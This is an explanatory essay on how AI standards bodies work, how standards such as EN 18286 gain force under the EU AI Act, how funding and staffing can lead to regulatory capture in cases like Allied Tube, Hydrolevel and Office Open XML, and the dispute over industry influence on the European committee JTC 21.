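# The independence of AI standards bodies, and whether local values conflict with universal safety standards

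## What is an AI standards body, and when do its standards bind?

An AI standards body writes or approves technical rules for artificial intelligence. These rules cover what a term means, how a company should manage risk, how to test a model and what score is good enough. Some of these bodies are private associations, some are government offices, and the newest belong to AI companies. Their standards are usually voluntary when published, but following a few of them later becomes, in practice, the easiest way to sell a product lawfully. That is why people argue about who funds and runs these bodies and whose values the standards reflect.

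The usual formal definition of a standard comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private organisations whose members are national bodies. They define it as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi use this narrow definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on 50 interviews with standards experts, because a wider one takes in too many kinds of document. They also report that company consortia and government institutes now publish guidance, benchmarks and technical reports that often work much like formal standards. Any account of who controls the rules for AI therefore has to include these publishers.

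### Four kinds of body

A national standards body represents its country in ISO. Germany's is DIN, a private association. It runs committees in which German companies, researchers and other interested parties agree on a national position. DIN also sends experts to international meetings, casts Germany's vote and sells the finished documents.

National bodies meet in regional and international committees. ISO and the IEC share a subcommittee on AI called SC 42, in which each national delegation has an equal vote (Fort 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*). The European counterpart is JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, with the Danish national body as its secretariat. JTC 21 can adopt SC 42's documents unchanged, so a text from a worldwide committee may end up supporting a European law. Unlike SC 42, JTC 21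 also has the values of one region in its remit, since CEN-CENELEC describe its output as underpinning EU "legislation, policies, principles, and values".

Government AI institutes are a newer kind of standards body. The UK AI Security Institute, which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, studied the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that they were technical government offices with no regulatory powers, whose three core functions were research, standards and cooperation. The American institute began at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The centre's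 subject is broader than its name suggests, because the US government currently uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*.

AI companies also run bodies of their own. Microsoft, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, which Confino (2023) described at the time as a trade organisation meant to help write rules for the technology. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies hope to launch the authority by early 2027, without government oversight. They would pattern it on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would reportedly set rules for how companies test models before release, how they report safety incidents, and who qualifies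 as an outside auditor. Nobody has yet set out what it could do to a company that ignored its rules.

### The life of one standard

EN 18286 is a standard for quality management at organisations that provide AI systems. It is the first standard that CEN and CENELEC completed to support the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, so its route shows how the formal system works.

At ISO and the IEC, members propose standards and decide whether to take them up. EN 18286 instead began with a request from the European Commission, the EU's executive, for standards in ten areas that the AI Act covers. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request. The Commission therefore chose the topic, but it has no vote on the text.

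JTC 21 assigned the drafting to its Working Group 2, on "operational aspects". Participants in such a group are experts, most of whom join through their national bodies, and they work towards consensus rather than voting by country. Some European interest groups can also take part. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* notes that ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed from the beginning. But drafting is long and highly technical. According to Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, large multinationals that can keep teams of specialists do most of it, while charities, small firms and academics struggle to keep up.

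The draft went out for public comment, a stage called "enquiry", on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. From this point anyone may comment, but only through a national body. DIN (2026) published a German and English edition on 20 February and took comments until 20 April. A copy cost from €149.80, which is a significant expense for a volunteer but not for a software company. National bodies collect what they receive and pass their comments back to the European drafters, who decide what to change.

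The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. Only national standards bodies vote at this stage, not companies, trade unions or ANEC, so a German firm that dislikes a clause has to persuade DIN's committee. Larger countries' votes count for more in CEN and CENELEC, unlike in SC 42.

National bodies then publish the text as their own. The British body, BSI, published its edition on 23 July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the European publication a week later.

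At that moment EN 18286 was a finished standard with no special standing under the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, it gained that standing on 14 October 2026, when it became applicable as a harmonised standard after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. BSI was already advertising the legal benefit in July, before the standard had it, in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026).

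### How a voluntary document gains force

The legal benefit is the *presumption of conformity*. Once the Commission has cited a standard, authorities must start by assuming that a firm following it meets the requirements the standard covers. This matters because the AI Act sets general requirements and leaves the technical detail to others. Article 17, for instance, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to have a quality management system. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, which the Act classes as high-risk, could design its own quality system and be ready to argue, clause by clause, that it satisfies Article 17. Or it could follow the standard EN 18286 and receive the presumption once the Commission has cited it.

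The presumption extends only to what the standard covers, so good quality management under EN 18286 does not show that the ranking software is accurate or that a human can overrule it. The presumption can also fail. Lewis and colleagues describe how a national market surveillance authority that suspects a breach can demand technical documentation, and even copies of the code, and can order changes, impose a fine or take the system off the market. The firm can also choose to comply other than by following the standard.

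Few firms are likely to want that freedom, since using it means carrying the burden of proof. The Act lists some high-risk uses separately from already regulated products. For most of these, with the exception of remote biometric identification, the provider certifies itself, with no outside inspection before sale. This makes the standards committee's text more important, because the firm checks its own work against it. As a fallback, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself where harmonised standards are impossible or insufficient.

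In Case C-588/21 P, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, because people should be able to read what has in effect become law. But standards organisations charge for their documents, and free access could reduce the income that pays for convening committees and checking quality. ISO and the IEC responded to the ruling with a court case of their own.

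A standard can also gain force while remaining formally voluntary, even if no statute mentions it. A government department can require suppliers to conform to the standard as a condition of a purchasing contract. A court deciding whether a company was negligent can treat a recognised standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. An insurer can ask for a certificate of conformity before it covers a risk, or charge more without one.

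Customers can also press companies to adopt standards, though Roberts and Ziosi doubt that they do so strongly in AI. In some industries one dominant buyer demands certification and its suppliers comply. AI models go to buyers in every sector, so no single customer has that much power over developers. Their interviewees said that companies were beginning to use ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI, but that most other international AI standards had few adopters. One reason they gave was competition from standards-like documents published by consortia and government institutes. World trade rules also promote international standards to some extent, by encouraging countries to base their regulations on them. On this evidence, the law is the strongest influence on whether companies adopt standards, at least those about safety and ethics, which bring less immediate profit than standards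 that make products compatible, such as those for plugs and sockets.

### Process and result

The requirements of a binding standard depend on its type. A *process standard* prescribes how an organisation should work, such as by keeping records, assigning responsibility for risks and reviewing incidents. A *result standard* specifies what the product must achieve, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum share of dangerous requests refused in a specified test. EN 18286 is a process standard, so two companies can both follow it faithfully and sell systems that behave very differently.

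Fort found in 2024 that standards organisations had begun with terminology and were moving on to process and management, with more work to do on measurement and product testing. This is partly because nobody can sensibly set a pass mark for a property that nobody knows how to measure, and partly because agreement is difficult. Fort gives a safety threshold for advanced models as an example of a standard suited to a group of like-minded countries, because a threshold reflects how much risk the people who set it will tolerate. She suggests plans for responding to incidents as a standard that the United States and China might share.

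This makes process standards attractive to a committee whose members disagree about values, but the disagreement remains. An instruction to "reduce risks to an acceptable level" leaves someone, usually the company, to decide what is acceptable. Lewis and colleagues describe a related habit in the formal bodies, which confine fundamental rights and ethics to technical reports that impose no requirements.

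### What independence consists of

When a standards body can shift legal burdens, people have a reason to try to influence it. Its independence depends on its funding, its appointments and its freedom to publish, which are easier to judge separately.

*Money* means who pays, and whether the payer can stop. ISO and the IEC earn money by selling documents, so they don't rely on one donor, but they have a reason to defend paywalls. AI institutes depend on government budgets. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million for the British institute until 2030 and $10 million for the American one for 2024/25. A multi-year commitment gives a government fewer opportunities to threaten a cut.

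*Appointments* means who chooses the leaders and who can remove them. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would become both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. This is not improper, since the institute is part of the government. But a secure budget alone would not make such a body independent of ministers.

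*Freedom to publish* means whether a body can release a test result, a draft or a dissenting view that its funder or overseer dislikes. It matters especially to an institute without regulatory powers, which has little besides its findings to influence others with. For committees, the more pressing problem is how much outsiders can see. Roberts and Ziosi used interviews partly because many standards organisations publish very little about who proposed a standard or helped to draft it. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the matter on 27 November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

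Weakness in any of these parts can open the way to capture, the steering of a public-interest body towards an interested party.

### Whose values, and which rules for everyone

*Alignment* means making an AI system behave as intended and in keeping with chosen values. An assistant told to book the cheapest train that arrives before nine is aligned in this case if it books that train rather than a more expensive one that earns its maker a commission. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023, refers to "alignment with human intent" without specifying which humans.

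A *local alignment standard* answers that question for one country or culture, such as a rule that chatbots on sale in a country must use its official name for a disputed island. A *universal safety requirement* is meant to hold everywhere, such as a rule that no chatbot, in any language, should explain to a user how to make nerve gas. Those two rules don't conflict. Fairness is harder to classify as local or universal. Most countries forbid some discrimination in hiring, but their laws differ widely, and Roberts and Ziosi conclude that no universal formula can make a language model fair. A standard for the job-ranking software would have to adopt one idea of fairness or leave the choice to each country.

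One question is how a standards body, especially a national one, can stay independent of the companies, donors and politicians who fund or oversee it. Another is whether standards that write a country's own values into AI conflict with safety requirements meant to apply everywhere. The two are connected because someone, often a standards body, has to decide which rules count as local and which as universal. For example, a rule might restrict what chatbots may tell voters about an election. The Bletchley signatories named disinformation among the risks that advanced AI might amplify, so a government that controlled its standards body could present the rule as a safety measure and use it to silence critics. Conversely, a company that controlled a standards body could call an expensive safety test a local preference and leave it out of the common minimum.

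## How can money and staffing shape what a standard says?

A funder influences a standards body mainly through the power to stop paying. The important questions about each source of income are therefore who could withdraw it and what they might want in return for continuing to pay. The last column of this table is inference, because threats to withdraw money are seldom recorded.

| Source of income | Who can withhold it | What the threat could buy |
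|---|---|---|
| Taxes | The ministry or parliament that sets the budget | A softer report, a change of topic or a more agreeable director |
| Sales of standards | Buyers, each of whom spends little | Hardly anything on a single clause |
| Membership fees | Any member, and large members most effectively | A delay, or a better place in a drafting group |
| Certification fees | Firms that can move to another certifier | Lenient audits |
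| Seconded staff | The employer, by recalling them | Control of the timetable, and often of the draft |
| Grants | The donor, usually at renewal | The choice of topic |
| Levies (compulsory charges on an industry, fixed by law) | No single payer, only the legislature | Little for one firm, more for an industry that lobbies together |

A standards body with thousands of small payers can afford to lose any one of them, unlike a body with only one payer. Grants add a further difficulty when they are *earmarked*, meaning that the donor requires the body to spend the money on a specific purpose. An earmark can shape a work programme without any threat from the donor, because the body starts with the topics that have funding.

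The contribution of seconded and volunteer staff is easy to underrate because their salaries don't appear in the standards body's accounts. In the early 1980s the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) had an annual budget of just over $12 million and published more than 400 codes and standards, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). That would be about $30,000 per code even if ASME had spent nothing on its magazine, research or teaching. ASME could operate on this budget because volunteers from industry and government did much of the work. If an employer recalls such a volunteer, the body loses expertise that it could not afford to hire.

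### When influence counts as capture

A committee may follow a company's advice because the company has power over it, or because the advice is good. The economist George Stigler favored the first explanation, arguing in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries, as a rule, acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit.

His argument starts from the government's power to forbid, which companies lack. A government can keep newcomers out of a market or suppress a substitute product, as butter producers would like it to do with margarine. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can supply both. The public usually fails to outbid the industry because its losses are spread across many people. Suppose a rule gives five firms $2 million each and costs ten million customers $2 each. The customers lose twice as much as the firms gain, but each firm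 has good reason to hire a lobbyist and no customer does. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that laws written for a particular technology tend to protect the largest companies in it.

The theory predicts that big technology firms will ask for rules that shut out rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that these firms have seldom done so in recent decades. It also points out that capture can happen without corruption, and that schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies would have their own reasons to try to influence an AI regulator.

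Stigler's theory makes capture easy to suspect and hard to rule out, because almost any rule benefits somebody in the industry. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone alleging capture must first say what the public interest required, in terms a critic could dispute. They must then show that the rule departed from it in the industry's favour, and that the industry intended and caused this. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish *weak capture*, where the rule still does more good than harm, from *strong capture*, where the public would be better off with no rule or a different regulator.

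### Packing a vote

The National Electrical Code sets rules for wiring buildings in the United States. A private association, the National Fire Protection Association, revises it every three years, and many states and cities then adopt it as law. Around 1980 the code allowed steel pipes for carrying wires through walls. Carlon, which made a plastic alternative, asked the association to allow it too. An expert panel agreed, and the proposal went to a vote at the association's annual meeting in May 1980.

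Anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote at that meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, signed up 155 people, and the Federal Trade Commission and the US government later told an appeals court that Allied had paid their dues and expenses. Allied's lawyer conceded at oral argument in the Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988) that the recruits included employees, sales agents and the wife of a sales director. Together the steel companies had 230 votes at the meeting, and Carlon lost by 394 to 390.

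Carlon sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million. Allied argued that it had followed the association's rules and that lobbying for a change in the law is legal. The Supreme Court rejected both defences in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The Court held that a private association does not become a legislature because legislatures copy its code, and that following the association's rules is no defence when those rules don't adequately guard against members with a financial interest in the result.

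Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the industry's intent is beyond doubt, and so is its effect on the meeting, which was decided by four votes. It is much less clear whether the result departed from the public interest. Allied's lawyer pointed to scientific evidence that the plastic was dangerous in a fire. The association's directors still had doubts about safety when they rejected Carlon's last appeal, and in 1984 the code allowed the plastic only in buildings of up to three storeys. The jury found that packing the meeting had been a substantial factor in excluding the plastic, but also that Carlon had received a full and effective appeal. Without the recruits, the meeting might have approved the plastic, though a panel of disinterested fire engineers might still have refused it.

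The struggle over Office Open XML, Microsoft's file format for documents and spreadsheets, took place in dozens of countries at once. Governments were beginning to ask for open standards when they bought software, so Microsoft had much to gain from ISO approval. The trade association Ecma International submitted the format to ISO and the IEC under a fast-track procedure in December 2006. To pass, it needed two-thirds of the votes from countries taking part in the responsible committee, and no more than a quarter of all national votes could be against it.

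A Swedish working group had discussed the format for six months and seemed likely to reject it. More than 20 companies joined in the days before the vote, many of them with links to Microsoft, according to The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007). A new participant paid 15,000 kronor, about $2,000, to join the group, plus a general membership fee of 2,000 kronor for a small company. The group voted 25 to 6 in favour, with three abstentions, according to The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007).

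A Microsoft employee emailed two partner firms asking them to take part in the Swedish vote, and mentioned marketing help and extra support. Microsoft admitted this in a blog post, *Open XML*, but said the employee had withdrawn the offer within hours and that it hadn't affected the result. The post also said that IBM had been calling the same firms to ask for "no" votes, and that Google had joined late too. The Swedish standards body confirmed that both sides had recruited at the last minute and said its rules allowed it. It later threw out the vote because one company had voted twice, so Sweden abstained. Edge (2007) pointed out in *OOXML loses a battle* that this still helped Microsoft, because Sweden would otherwise have voted no and abstentions are left out of the two-thirds calculation.

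Some countries also upgraded to full voting status late. Edge cites a count of eleven that did so in the two weeks before the ballot closed, of which nine voted yes, one voted no and one abstained. Nobody showed that Microsoft was behind this. The format still failed on both measures. Microsoft's *Voting on DIS 29500* quotes ISO's result as 53% in favour among participating countries and 26% against among all voters.

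The standard passed on the second attempt. After a meeting in Geneva to settle objections, national bodies had 30 days to change their votes, and by the end of March 2008 the figures were 75% in favour and 14% against, according to ISO (2008). ISO credited the revisions made in Geneva for the result. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but their appeals drew too little support, and ISO and the IEC cleared the standard for publication. The recruiting in Sweden is well documented, but this is a weaker case of capture than its reputation suggests, because the recruiting did not decide the international result and experts still disagreed about whether the format deserved approval.

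The recruiting did damage other work. ISO's committee on document formats grew from 23 members to 48 in under a year, according to *P Country Upgrades Continue*, a blog post by a critic of the process. Many of the newcomers had no interest in the committee's other business. A committee ballot fails automatically if more than half of the full members don't vote, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *Summary of Voting on JTC 1/SC 34 N 870* (2007) records one that failed this way the day after the big vote closed. That December, a working group complained in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *Report on WG1 activity for December 2007 Meeting* (2007) that about two-thirds of the new members were ignoring their duty to vote. Both camps were at fault. *Name'n and Shame'n Where the Credit is Due* relays a tally of one later ballot in which the absentees included 12 countries that had backed Microsoft's format and nine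 that had opposed it.

### Controlling the interpretation

Winning a vote on a standard takes hundreds of people, but in the Hydrolevel case two men did comparable harm to a competitor without changing the standard.

ASME's boiler code required every heating boiler to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell to a certain level. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 a newer company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller with a device that waited briefly before cutting off the fuel, so that bubbles and surges would not trigger it. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. Another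 McDonnell & Miller executive signed it.

ASME's staff followed their routine and passed the letter to Hardin to answer. He called his reply "unofficial", which let him avoid showing it to the rest of the subcommittee. He wrote that a time delay gave no positive assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME's letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. ASME later issued a clarification, but customers stayed away, and Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for salvage.

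This case comes much closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. The public interest is easy to state because the code gave the water level at which the fuel had to be cut off. The appeals court pointed out that Hardin's conclusion did not follow from the code, since a device placed high enough on the boiler could delay briefly and still cut off the fuel in time. The intent and authorship are also on record. According to Hoke (2011), the general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer, an insurance company, for $75,000, while ASME kept fighting the case and ended up with a $4.5 million judgment against it. The U.S. Supreme Court held ASME responsible because it had lent the two men its reputation and was in the best position to stop them from abusing it.

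An AI standard that requires companies to reduce risk to "an acceptable level" leaves far more room for interpretation than one that sets a measurable limit. Whoever answers companies' questions about that phrase may have more influence than the people who voted for it.

### Paying for access

Enron, the American energy company, is the usual example of a donor that hoped to influence the people who set standards. In February 2001 the trustees of the foundation behind the international accounting standards asked Enron for $100,000 a year for five years. The trustees did not write the accounting rules, but they appointed the people who did. Enron was not bound by the international rules, because it reported under US rules written by a different board. It still had a stake in accounting standards, because it kept large debts in separate entities and the standards decide when a company must show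 such debts as its own.

David Duncan, who led Enron's audit at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, wrote in an email that Enron's chief accounting officer was inclined to agree to the request. He added that the officer wanted to know whether the money would bring formal or informal access to the rule-making process. Senator Carl Levin made the email public in February 2002, after Enron collapsed.

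The email is good evidence of what a donor wanted, but not that the trustees offered it or that any accounting rule changed, so the case falls well short of capture. It still shows why voluntary donations cause trouble even when everyone behaves properly. The trustees had to raise money from companies with an interest in accounting rules, and they also appointed the people who wrote those rules.

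### Drafts, careers and information

A company can also influence a standard without packing a meeting or paying anyone, for example by writing the first draft. Microsoft wrote the original text of Office Open XML, which was more than 6,000 pages long, so every other participant began by reacting to Microsoft's choices. National bodies sent in 3,500 comments, which the organisers reduced to just over 1,000 issues for a five-day meeting. At eight hours a day, that left less than two and a half minutes for each issue. The delegates discussed the issues that mattered most to them and voted on the rest. A small flaw in the draft was therefore likely to survive unless someone had the time to find it and the standing to make it a priority.

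Experts' careers can also influence a standard. An expert who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason not to annoy it now, and one who has spent twenty years in an industry may share its outlook without noticing. The second effect is easier to measure. Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, found that members of the US accounting standards board with a background in financial services were more likely to propose rules that value assets at current market prices. This is a correlation, and such rules may be good ones, but it suggests that appointments can influence a standard even if nobody applies pressure.

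A company can also be the only party that knows the facts. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that this is especially true of AI. Governments lack the technical knowledge to turn general aims into working rules, so they hand the task to industry standards organisations, and decisions about values then go to people whom voters can't remove. (Clark works at Anthropic, so he knows the problem from the industry's side.)

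*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) provides the first systematic evidence on these channels in AI policy, drawn from interviews with 17 experts about how industry influences the rules. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers take up. Thirteen named advocacy such as lobbying, ten named influence over academic research, and nine named the management of information. Seven named officials' deference to prestigious companies, and seven named influence through the media. These figures show how many experts raised each concern, not how often each kind of influence occurs or how well it works. The interviewees worried mostly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, which is nearly the opposite of Stigler's prediction.

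*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) later tested one of these concerns, that companies bury officials in technical material, and found evidence against it. The study collected 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the evidence that each comment cited. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups gave more than twice as many citations as businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Businesses did not stand out for citing their own work either. Over half of all self-citations came from 38 of the 779 organisations and other commenters, and those 38 included more civil society groups than companies.

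This is evidence against the simple view that industry wins by volume, at least in public comments. It is less informative about facts that only a company has. A developer that describes its own unpublished test results may cite nothing, so a count of citations would miss information that officials can't get elsewhere. Tran and colleagues also note that companies have large advantages in lobbying, congressional testimony and the press.

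### One firm and one charity

An example with invented numbers shows how an imbalance can arise when everyone follows the rules. Suppose 20 national bodies each have one vote on a new AI standard, which needs 14 votes to pass. A software firm has branches in seven of these countries, and each branch may join its national committee. The firm gives one employee in each branch 40 working days a year for committee work, or 280 days in all. A charity has one expert in one country, who can spare 15 days.

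When the draft goes out for comment, the firm writes 30 comments and submits them through all seven committees. The drafters receive 210 comments from seven countries and ten from the charity. They may well merge the duplicates, but an objection from seven countries still looks like a widespread concern. The firm doesn't control any committee's final vote, because it has only one of 12 seats on each and must persuade the other members. If it persuades all seven committees to vote no, at most 13 votes remain in favor, one too few for the standard to pass. The charity, arguing just as well, can win over only one country.

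Each committee charges €2,000 a year. The firm's experts cost €600 a day and the charity's costs €400. The firm spends €182,000, or about 0.02% of its annual sales of €1 billion, while the charity spends €8,000, or 2% of its budget of €400,000. Relative to its means, the charity pays about a hundred times as much, yet it gets only 15 days of work to the firm's 280. Waiving the charity's fee would free enough money for just five more days, so in this example salaries matter far more than committee fees.

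### Why an industry majority proves little by itself

Still, a standards committee needs people who know the product, and most of them work in the industry. A committee without anyone who had run a large AI model might demand a test that no laboratory can perform, or one that every model passes. Hoke argues that experts with a stake in the outcome belong on these committees, provided that they disclose their interests and negotiate in good faith, and that the committee balances those interests. The Federal Trade Commission took a similar view in its brief in the Allied Tube case. It acknowledged that private standards can help competition, and that giving a committee accurate information about the dangers of a rival's product would generally be lawful.

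The reply is correct but incomplete. A committee on which 15 of 20 members come from industry may write a demanding standard, particularly if the companies want different things, as Microsoft and IBM did. Carpenter also argues, and Tran and colleagues repeat, that a rule can match one group's wishes without that group having captured anyone. But a headcount can also be falsely reassuring, since James and Hardin didn't need a majority, only a procedure that let one of them answer his own question.

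Better evidence would come from comparing the first draft with the final text, finding out who asked for each change, and checking the reasons they gave, but standards bodies rarely publish enough to allow this. ASME conducted its own investigation of the Hydrolevel affair and concluded that all its officials had acted properly, without discovering that James had helped write the original letter. His role came out only when he testified before a Senate subcommittee in March 1975, nearly four years after ASME sent the reply. Carpenter and Moss's test guards against careless accusations, but where the records are closed, it will also clear some standards bodies that deserve to be accused.

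## Have companies captured Europe's AI standards?

JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act, is the best-documented case of possible capture in AI standards. Since January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission and the European Ombudsman have argued in public about who sits on the committee and how it works. Its job is also unusually political. Harmonised standards used to deal with hazards such as flammable toys. *Bias baked in*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, cites the researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who point out that the AI Act is the first law to use such standards for fundamental rights. JTC 21 therefore has to write rules on matters such as bias in hiring software, and many of its members work for companies that sell AI.

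### Two incompatible headcounts

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, compiled its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, added others whom those people named as participants, and found a few more through conference biographies. Of the 143 people it identified, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks and 13 from civil society. The remaining 29 fell outside these four groups.

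More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one person on the list. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each. These counts depend on who is considered a representative. Euronews (2025) reported at least three people from Google, while Corporate Europe Observatory lists one current employee and two people who recently worked there.

The group admits that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership. It also writes that there is no reason to suspect a bias in who reports membership online. That seems too optimistic, because consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have much more reason to advertise a committee seat than civil servants do. The count probably overstates the share of consultants, though nobody knows by how much.

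In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority among the more than 200 registered experts, and called this normal for highly technical standards. A year later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It based this on a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness had sent to members in March 2025. The Commission did not give the exact shares or the number of people who answered, and the results are on an online platform that outsiders cannot open.

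Both figures could be true. The questionnaire may have counted consultants as "independents". If the 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list were counted that way, industry's share of the same 143 people would fall from 55% to 38%. Missing names could have an equally large effect. Suppose the committee had exactly 200 experts, including all 143 on the list. Companies and consultancies would then make up 39% of the committee if the other 57 experts all came from outside industry, and about two-thirds if all 57 worked for industry. Who replied also matters, because people who care about diversity are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

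Nobody outside the committee can settle this, and apparently the Commission can't either. It told the Ombudsman that the platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The committee's code of conduct adds to the secrecy, although less than its critics suggest. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as a promise not to reveal other participants' identity or affiliation, but the fuller wording in the Commission's reply covers only information missing from the official minutes and allows disclosure with consent. The minutes are also confidential, however, so the difference helps outsiders little.

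A few national bodies publish the membership of their AI committees, and these lists are better evidence than LinkedIn profiles. The membership of national committees also matters more, because national bodies cast the votes. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry held more than half of the seats on the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society had 4% of the French seats and two of the 89 British ones. Branches of Philips outnumbered civil society organisations on the Dutch committee.

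### How a large company can use its seats

Corporate Europe Observatory also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards, who explained that a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. Some said that companies also pay consultants to take part in countries where they have no office, and consultants don't have to name their clients. One expert recalled people from seven countries raising their hands to voice much the same opinion. It looked like consensus until the expert realised that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also saw experts from different countries who worked for the same company defend each other's comments.

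Companies can influence the first draft as well. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company with an internal policy on the subject can submit it. If the standard ends up close to that policy, the company has less to change later.

Newcomers struggle to keep up. An expert from a non-profit organisation needed nine months just to get access to the documents. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people really follow the work and that at most five write the standards. If that is typical, neither headcount measures who writes the standards, since a committee with mostly civil society members could still leave the drafting to a few company employees.

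According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. JTC 21 held its February 2024 plenary meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The European Commission replied that the host country's standards body chooses the venue, and that the meeting after Dublin took place at a university in Bath. Company employees heading delegations is a more serious concern than meeting in a company's office, which is weak evidence of capture. Heads must present the position their national body has agreed, but one expert said a head can abstain in a way that makes everyone else object, or support a position without enthusiasm.

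These accounts need some caution because a campaign group chose the interviewees, several were anonymous, and some worked for organisations that compete with companies for influence. But Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said on the record that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, and that many participants prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements.

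Companies don't hold all the influential posts, however. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads Working Group 2, which writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights in the drafts. They can argue in the working groups but can't vote on the finished text.

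### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, so the complaint was about the Commission's supervision of them. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, make consultants name their clients, and secure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September.

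Her opening letter relied on *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. An Irish builder had sued a supplier over defective stone, and the case depended partly on a harmonised standard for such material. The Court held that the standard was part of EU law although a private body had written it, and that the Commission must subject the work of these bodies to "detailed monitoring". The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho wrote in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that this position seemed difficult to reconcile with recent case law.

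In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission conceded that it had to monitor the process in detail. It listed seven officials who attend JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and said that its staff would assess each finished standard before citing it. It also pointed out that EU countries and the European Parliament can object to a standard after citation, in which case the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

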